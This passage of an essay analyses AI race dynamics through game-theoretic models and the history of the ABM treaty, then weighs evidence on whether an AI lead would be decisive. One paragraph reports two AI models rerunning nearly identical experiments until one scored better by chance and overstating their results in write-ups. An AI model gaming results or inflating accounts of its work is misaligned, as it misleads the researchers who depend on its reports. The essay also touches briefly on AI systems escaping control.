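By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Missile defenses threatened to change that, especially for the side that struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one builds a defense that can stop 100. If the other side launches all its warheads, 900 get through. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 900 on the ground, it can stop the remaining 100. A technology that could do this would meet one of the two conditions that Katzke and Futerman set for a decisive military advantage.

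In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defenses. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The treaty had no end date, so there was no last round to plan for, although either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission handled complaints. A nationwide defense needed large radars that took years to build, so each side could expect to notice if the other started building one and to add missiles before it was ready.

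The treaty had one serious test. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed early-warning radars. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty rather than respond with a trigger strategy, but said it might declare a material breach and would not conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons while the violation continued. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviets agreed to dismantle it. The threat of losing future agreements may have worked, though by then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending anyway.

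Restraint also required little sacrifice, because neither country had a defense that worked well against a large attack. Adding warheads generally cost less than adding the interceptors needed to stop them. American voters had protested against nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities, and in 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on whether to go ahead with a missile defense system, until the vice president broke the tie in its favor. The United States completed the one site the treaty allowed in 1975 and shut most of it down within months. Since it gave up even a defense it was permitted to keep, fear of punishment was probably not its only reason for restraint.

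The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice. Bush argued that it prevented the United States from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. A two-player game leaves out this motive because the threat came from third parties. The Soviet Union had also collapsed, and Russia was poorer and less able to punish the United States for withdrawing. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security. Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an unimplemented agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Only weeks earlier, however, the two presidents had signed a new treaty limiting deployed warheads.

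Russia could respond mildly because the Americans had not gained a decisive lead. They later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which might stop a small North Korean attack but not Russia's many hundreds of missile warheads. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defenses and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. If so, the punishment came 16 years after the defection, when the officials who had chosen to leave the treaty were long out of office.

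## Formal models of the race to advanced AI

In many formal models of the race to advanced AI, whoever arrives first gets a prize and the loser has no further move. The loser can't respond as Russia could, by building new weapons after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or as the railways could, by starting a price war after a rival cheated. Other models let competition continue for as long as both sides survive.

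Early work left out time. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that choose once how much safety to give up for speed. They found that competition, and even knowing more about a rival's progress, could make disaster more likely.

### A race that ends with AGI

Abraham and colleagues begin with a game in which two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

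A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, keeping to the baseline is the best reply to a rival that does the same. Accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because both countries then lose c either way.

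In a made-up example where A is 100, B is 0, x is 0.3 and c is 5, a country that accelerates alone gains 20 and loses 5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 50 | 25 |
| **Accelerate** | 65 | 45 |

In the repeated version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. The continuation probability, again written p, is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In each round without AGI, ordinary progress in AI gives each country C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. With C = 2, D = 1, E = 0 and F = 3, these interim payoffs are those of the common matrix.

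If two countries always keep to the baseline, each can expect 50 when AGI arrives and gets 2 in every earlier round. There are p/(1 − p) earlier rounds on average, so cooperation is worth 50 + 2p/(1 − p) to each country.

A country that accelerates against a trigger player gets 65 if AGI arrives at once, which has probability 1 − p. Otherwise it gets 3 for the round, and both countries accelerate from then on, which is worth 45 + p/(1 − p). Defection is therefore worth

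65(1 − p) + p[3 + 45 + p/(1 − p)].

| p | Cooperation | Defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| 0.9 | 68.0 | 57.8 |

The exact turning point is about 0.702. For any payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium if

c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) ≥ (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left-hand side is what a defector loses, which is the safety of an unhurried arrival of AGI and the better interim payoffs of a race at the baseline pace. The right-hand side is what it gains from one round alone in front, which is better odds if AGI arrives in that round and a higher interim payoff if it doesn't.

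Cooperation in this example depends on the threat of punishment. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that fix their pace at the start and keep it until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates alone then gets 3 instead of 2 in every interim round and has better odds of winning the prize, so cooperation fails at every value of p.

Cooperation also requires more trust when the AGI prize is included. At p = 0.9, a country must think there is at least a 22 percent chance that its rival uses the trigger strategy, twice the figure for the common matrix alone. The countries can also tolerate less delay in detection, four rounds at p = 0.9 compared with six in the common matrix. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, since a country cannot punish acceleration that it doesn't notice.

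Cooperation can survive even though the winner takes everything and the loser can never respond, for two reasons. First, somebody wins the race even if both countries hold back, so mutual cooperation leaves each with an even chance of the prize. Second, defecting improves a country's odds for only one round, because its rival then accelerates too and the odds return to even. That advantage is worth little when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular round. Doubling the prize to 200 raises the p that cooperation requires from 0.70 to 0.81, and a prize of 1,000 raises it only to 0.92.

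The assumption that p is constant is less harmless. Research accumulates, so AGI may become more likely with each round, a case that Abraham and colleagues leave to future work. If both countries could foresee the round in which p would become too low for cooperation, cooperation would unravel from that round back to the first, just as it does when the last round is known. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore protects cooperation in this model only if it lasts until the race ends.

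Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is much less hopeful about repetition. In Root's one-shot model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, then repeated play, then pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes competition worse.

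The likely explanation is that players can harm each other in Root's model but not in Abraham and colleagues' model. A country that accelerates for a round leaves its rival able to do the same in the next. A country that sabotages its rival, or strikes first, may leave it too weak to respond, and the attacker gains more from that weakness when the future is longer. In any case, if mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of a single round, it remains an equilibrium when the game is repeated. The two RAND papers therefore differ on what a defection does to the other side, not on the folk theorem.

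Root's model gives the two countries a reason to cooperate only when it includes risks that build up over time and threaten them both, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

### Shared risk without repetition

A shared danger can create a stag hunt in a race that happens only once. Suppose two states can each pause or build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, the system escapes control with probability d, and both states then get D, a large negative number. If the system stays under control, the builder gets W and the other state gets L. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk is still d.

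A state whose rival pauses can expect (1 − d)W − d|D| from building, and 0 from pausing. Pausing is better if d|D| is larger than (1 − d)W, which rearranges to

d > W/(W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

If a rival builds, the danger is present whether or not the state builds too. If the system stays under control, building gives the state an even chance of W instead of a certain L, so it raises the state's expected payoff by (1 − d)(W − L)/2. Building is therefore the best reply to building, and above the threshold the game is a stag hunt.

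The threshold does not depend on L, because a state cannot lose the race if its rival pauses. Fear of losing, however great, therefore cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how confident each state must be that its rival will pause. The next table gives the minimum belief, which is the lowest probability of a rival's pausing at which a state should pause too, when winning is worth 1 and doom −9.

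| Risk of doom (d) | Minimum belief if losing is worth −1 | Minimum belief if losing is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None is enough | None is enough |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

At a risk of 20 percent, a state that thinks defeat would be as bad as victory would be good should pause even if the chance that its rival will pause is slightly below half. A state that expects defeat to mean subjugation should build unless it is fairly confident that its rival will pause. A pause by both states can therefore be an equilibrium even when losing would be intolerable, but the fear of losing may still prevent it.

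The two states must also roughly agree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 5 percent, it will build regardless of what its rival does. A rival that puts the risk at 30 percent and knows the first state will build will also build, because that is the best response to a state that builds, so the more optimistic state in effect decides for both. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the states share an assessment of the risk, and they suggest that differing perceptions could change both states' choices.

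The calculation also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each system had an independent 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the combined risk from two builders would be 36 percent. A state whose rival builds would then do better to pause if losing is worth −1, but would still do better to build if losing is worth −3.

The two routes to a stag hunt can make up for each other's weaknesses, because the threat of retaliation is most effective when AGI is far off and the shared danger is most effective when AGI is close. In Abraham and colleagues' model, raising the shared cost c from 5 to 25 makes the one-shot game a stag hunt, because the cost then exceeds the gain of 20. Countries that fix their pace at the start cannot punish each other, but at p = 0.5 fear of catastrophe is enough to sustain cooperation, since keeping to the baseline is worth 52 and accelerating alone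 is worth 48. At p = 0.9, accelerating alone is worth 72 and keeping to the baseline only 68, because the country that accelerates collects the higher interim payoff for nine rounds on average before the danger arrives. Trigger strategies restore cooperation in this case.

### A leader and a laggard

In these examples the rivals start level, but Roussel and colleagues make one state, the frontrunner, more likely to win than the other, the laggard. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W now measures how much winning matters. Racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that does each side harm of size C.

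Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it will pause whatever its rival does. Combining the two states' thresholds gives four possible "worlds", which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which luck plays a small part.

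| Frontrunner's chance of winning at equal pace | Both race (Preemption) | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Only the laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The Trust world is a stag hunt. It covers a wide range of costs when the states are level, but that range shrinks and then disappears as the gap between them grows. With a large gap, the frontrunner would pause to avoid a catastrophe even if the laggard raced. But the laggard has little chance of winning safely, so it has less to lose by gambling. Assurance can't solve this, because the laggard would race even if it were certain the frontrunner would pause. To pause, the laggard would need a better payoff for coming second.

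Lowering W reduces the level of C at which a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium. In a race between equals, that level falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning. A government that wanted its rival to hold back might therefore do more by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI than by warning about the danger, though such a promise would be hard to enforce once the race was over.

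Roussel and colleagues also report that uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier. Doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the threshold between equals from 1.6 to 0.8. But in their formulas this measure determines how much luck matters, and a higher value reduces the advantage from racing. Some state always wins in the model, so the calculation doesn't include the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence.

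The "moratorium" in this model amounts to slow and very careful development, because one of the two pausing states still wins the full prize safely. At a 15 percent risk, a pause can therefore be supported even if doom is only 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. In the simpler game, where a pause means that nobody gets superintelligence, the same risk would require doom to be at least 5.7 times as bad. The model therefore supports a careful race more strongly than a ban.

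In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. They expect that in a game with many moves, a state would pause until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from moving ahead of its rival. If so, a moratorium that is stable today could later fail because it had made the technology safer.

### Firms that keep competing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that one firm eventually wins the race. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and neither can ever finish. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Safety research raises the maximum safe level of capability at speed g, a fraction of full speed. If the leading firm goes beyond that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

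Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does. The main trade-off is easiest to see if the risk above the safe level is a constant rate, λ. Suppose the firms start level at the edge of safety and discount the future at rate r. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), and each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profits. If both race, profits grow at α − β but may end at any moment, and each firm is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times current profits. Pacing is worth at least as much if

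λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's own growth by (1 − g)α and does nothing to slow the rival, so a temporary slowdown is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs create three regions. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. If safety advances at nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

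The middle region is another stag hunt, and its width, (1 − g)β, depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If β were zero, the region would vanish, although a firm that held back would still be exposed to any disaster its rival's racing caused. Fudenberg and Koh set the risk in their example at the equivalent of a constant 0.9. Joint pacing is then worth 0.4 and joint racing 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races, and then resumes racing once the rival catches up, gets only 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

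When λ is below 0.5, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both slow down, so the low-risk region is not a prisoner's dilemma for them. The race may still do the public great harm, because the firms count only their own lost profits. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether a race is socially desirable, but it is useful for showing that firms might decline to slow down even if they trusted each other completely.

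Trigger strategies add little here. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the risk is never above the upper cutoff, a threat to race forever can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing, which is the same lower cutoff as before. Each firm sees the other's speed at once and can match it, so a defector gains no head start and benefits only if it prefers joint racing to pacing.

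However, companies can conceal their most advanced models. In an extension, a model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to generate profits and risk, only after a deployment lag. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and keep the lead it has built. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to a constant risk, with the same values of α, β, r and g. Their time unit does not correspond to calendar time, so the last column shows how much a secret race of that length would raise the defector's later profits, compared with a race between equals.

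| Risk (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Lasting gain in profits from that head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1 or more | Any lag | No limit |

When the risk is moderate, even a small hidden lead undermines pacing. At this level of risk, the firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer pacing but each would race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

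Greater patience raises the longest tolerable lag. With λ at 0.9, cutting the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises it from 0.61 to 1.41. When the risk also rises with distance above the safe level, patient firms find pacing attractive at a lower level of danger, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

But patient firms do not always choose the safest form of cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ is less than α, two firms can do better than pacing by taking turns at risky development. Each tolerates the danger during its rival's turn because it expects a profitable turn of its own. Such an agreement would sustain cooperation, as the folk theorem says is possible, but development would still be unsafe.

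### Stopping, detection and trust

Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can always speed up again. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can only stop permanently. In this model, advancing the technology is dangerous but using what already exists is not, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can push the technology only to a limited extent. This is because, past a certain point, a firm will stop if its rival has, and a firm that foresees this can safely stop first.

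Delay makes going first a gamble. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the news of a stop reaches the rival at a random time, at an average rate of ω. Until it does, the rival keeps advancing, the stopped firm's profits shrink and the danger continues. With profits that grow and shrink at constant rates, as in their other paper, and a constant risk λ greater than α, stopping first is better than racing forever if

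ω > rα/(λ − α + β).

In the paper's example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1, so the threshold is 1/15, which means that news must arrive within 15 time units on average. At this level of risk, a disaster arrives after one unit on average. At the threshold, a firm that stops first therefore has only a one-in-sixteen chance that its rival will find out before disaster strikes. It is willing to take that chance because joint stopping is worth 10 times current profits, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times.

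If detection is slower than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, although stopping remains possible. If it is faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Patience also helps here, since halving r halves the speed of detection the firms need.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm assign some probability to its rival being an irrational type that never stops. This reverses the doubt in Kreps and colleagues' model, where a small chance that the rival is a committed reciprocator sustains cooperation. The outcome now depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational, with three zones of trust. The table shows these zones for the same example as probabilities that the rival is rational, converted from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

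| Average time to detect a stop | Low trust: both race in every equilibrium | Medium trust: stopping and racing are both equilibria | High trust: stopping first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 2 | Below 9% | 9% to 17% | Above 17% |
| 1.25 | Below 11% | 11% to 13% | Above 13% |

In the high-trust zone, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit. The limit is about 4 percent if detection takes two units of time on average and each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational.

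Faster detection moves the two boundaries in opposite directions. Stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Suppose two firms each put the chance of a rational rival at about 8 percent. If detection takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, they can stop together. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, they race in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm when trust is very low. The probabilities at which this happens are so small only because racing is almost suicidal in this example.

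These results depend on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems stayed dangerous, firms would compare how fast the risk grows with how fast their profits grow, and a high but steady risk would not stop them. More background danger could even prolong the race, since firms that expect to be ruined anyway have less to lose. Fudenberg and Koh also note that if firms could resume development, the threat to do so, as in a trigger strategy, might persuade them to stop earlier.

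### Prizes, profits and patience

A longer future helps restraint in Abraham and colleagues' example and in much of Fudenberg and Koh's work. It hurts restraint in Root's model, as it did in the earlier examples where a defector could win lasting dominance. The difference does not depend only on whether a firm can win a decisive lead or just lasting profits, because the winner in Abraham and colleagues' example can take everything and a higher p still supports cooperation. That distinction does fit Fudenberg and Koh's results. Their firms never win outright, so a firm that falls behind can always keep racing and the leader remains exposed to disaster.

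The cases differ in whether a head start lasts until the prize is awarded. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it disappears as soon as the rival accelerates. The table uses a version of the model that changes only that assumption, so that the first country to accelerate keeps its 70 percent chance of winning for the rest of the race. It shows how much better or worse cooperation is than defection at p = 0.9, using the original payoffs and varying how much the countries value a sure payoff one round away.

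| Value now of a sure unit in the next round | Head start lasts one round | Head start lasts until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.5 | −1.3 | −2.9 |
| 0.9 | +3.6 | −5.0 |
| 1 | +10.2 | −7.8 |

Patience makes cooperation worthwhile when the head start is brief, but it makes defection more tempting when the head start lasts, because retaliation can no longer restore even odds and a patient country cares more about the prize at the end. Perfectly patient countries could still cooperate if p were above about 0.94. Even then, their reason to cooperate would be ordinary progress before AGI, since defection would still give them better odds of the prize.

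Fudenberg and Koh's findings can reverse in the same way. With α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and r at 3, joint pacing is worth 0.4. A firm that could use a tiny secret lead to halt its rival permanently, and then advance no faster than safety allowed, would be worth more. Its profits would grow at gα, with no rival to erode them and almost no risk, so its value would be 1/(3 − 1), or 0.5. If the discount rate fell to 1.5, pacing would be worth 1 and halting the rival would be worth 2. Greater patience would therefore raise the gain from defecting from 25 percent to 100 percent. Such a lead would also remove the shared danger, because the leader would no longer need to race. The published model doesn't include this option, and a firm that gets ahead still faces the same risk as everyone else.

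The size of the prize matters even when no lead is certain to last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to research, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize. In Gan's illustrative calculation, the laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

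Gan then removes the contest for the prize but lets each laboratory go on ignoring the danger it creates for the others. This closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. The share attributed to the contest depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first, and averaging both orders gives 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions, and Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until the laboratories choose to race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore can't establish that real companies are racing for a prize. It does show that such a fast race is hard to explain by carelessness about shared danger alone.

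The three laboratories in Gan's model cannot punish one another because each sets its research share only once. If one adopts the coordinated pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound them all. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace without any threat of retaliation. In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete, and it would also help rivals outside the group.

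## Forecasts of whether an AI lead would be decisive

Formal models can't settle whether a real head start would last until AGI arrives, or what it would be worth.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A lead can be decisive in the sense used here with a smaller advantage, as long as rivals can no longer punish the leader.

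Bostrom argued that whether a lead would be decisive depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts only days, two rival projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, so a small head start could be decisive. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably advance together. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

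The argument for a decisive lead has four steps, and one can accept the early ones without the later ones:

1. A company or state gets ahead in AI capability.
2. Its capability grows faster than rivals can copy it or catch up.
3. It converts that capability into military or economic dominance.
4. It does so before rivals can respond, and the dominance lasts.

### How large are the leads today?

Measured leads in AI capability have been short. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that, on a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model scored 9.3 percent above the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 percent above it in February 2025.

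The lead among American companies has changed hands. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes how OpenAI pulled ahead after introducing reasoning models in 2024, and how Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and then took the lead.

These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so a rival can't be sure how far behind it is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing internal measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

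A lead of a few months mainly raises fear. The side behind can still speed up if the leader does, and the leader gains little beyond ordinary profits and prestige.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The second step usually rests on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. Companies have begun to report how much of that research AI does. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In a November sequel subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

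The averages hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI examined in September. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

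METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined confidential data at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

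Nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, and nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's later speed-up may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, and the exception was a test unlike the tasks on which companies had concentrated reinforcement learning.

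The most dramatic figure is for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's results for 13 models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That doesn't mean research was going seven times as fast. The commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used for this. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly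 the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss data.

Tests of whole research projects give less support to the feedback loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialized chips. Each model had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that it had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until a run scored better by chance, and both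 overstated their results in their write-ups.

Other tests of judgment had similar results. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes Princeton's CRUX project, in which researchers graded and rejected papers that agents had written on the researchers' own questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's autumn tests, in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

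Both sets of findings can be true, because agents may greatly speed up some parts of research while other parts limit overall progress. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled this bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time and nothing can replace the other half, making coding eight times as fast speeds up the project only 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Judgment could therefore limit the feedback loop for some time. But Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so this limit may not last.

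### Would a lead widen?

Even full automation of AI research need not produce runaway progress, because good ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the condition for runaway progress in terms of r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the cumulative research effort spent on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the rate of research. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the one before. At r = 1.5, each takes about 21 percent less time than the last, while at r = 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer.

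Accelerating progress doesn't necessarily let the leader keep widening its lead, because its rivals can go through the same acceleration later. Suppose that two developers follow the same path seven months apart. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its capability index since reasoning models appeared, so seven months is worth about 8 points. Suppose also that AI assistance doubles a developer's pace once it reaches a certain level. The leader then gains about 16 points before its rival reaches that level. After that, both move at the faster pace, so the gap stays at about 16 points and the rival is still seven months behind.

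With a tenfold speed-up, the leader would be about 82 points ahead, or nearly six years of progress at the old pace, but the rival would still be only seven months behind. The feedback loop alone increases what the leader can do during that delay without making the delay longer, which is why Bostrom put so much weight on the speed of takeoff. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a seven-month lead would be worth 14 months of earlier progress, which is valuable but far less than six years.

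The delay could also grow. The Rundown AI notes that companies can use their best models internally before anyone else has access to them. If a leader kept its strongest models private for longer, rivals could no longer use the common method of copying them, which is to train a model on their answers. A leader might also earn enough to outspend its rivals on chips, or its government might stop those rivals from buying chips.

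Other factors would shorten the delay. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would close most of the gap in a day, though running the model at the leader's scale would still take many chips. Research ideas leak too. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could "accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it expects rivals to benefit from what it knows. The follower may also have more computing power at a given stage than the leader had. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year. If the follower's grows that fast and it reaches the same stage seven months later, it could have about 2.6 times as much.

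Copying a published method still takes skill. Two newer models in Epoch AI's experiment had probably seen the paper that described the human method, but neither matched the human results. One tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failures.

A widening gap lowers the chance of later punishment only if the leader can do something irreversible before the follower catches up. Otherwise the follower can still retaliate, though with weaker AI.

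### From capability to power

A lead in AI capability becomes a large prize only if the leader can use it. Much of the economy may be slow to adopt better AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that neither those two models nor four others met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. New weapons also need factories, tests and trained crews, as the small American nuclear stockpile of the late 1940s showed.

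Those who think a lead would be decisive can reply that superintelligent AI would speed up the engineering too. It might design weapons that existing factories could make, or persuade people to build things for it. Nobody can test this today, but it matters a great deal because seven months, though perhaps a long time in software development, is a short time in which to rearm a country.

Cyberattacks are the most likely exception to the slow conversion of an AI lead into military power, since software doesn't have to be manufactured and works as soon as someone deploys it. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have what the company classes as critical cyber capabilities. A leader with such a model might be able to cripple a rival's AI projects, and so lengthen its lead, well before it could build a better missile. But OpenAI immediately restricted its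 own researchers' use of Astra. A leader that fears its own system may have to slow down when its lead is largest.

What a leader can do with its AI lead mostly affects the size of the prize. If the leader can only sell better services, the prize is a larger market share, which rivals can still compete for. If the leader can dictate terms to other governments, the prize may be so large that no later punishment would outweigh it.

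### Nuclear retaliation

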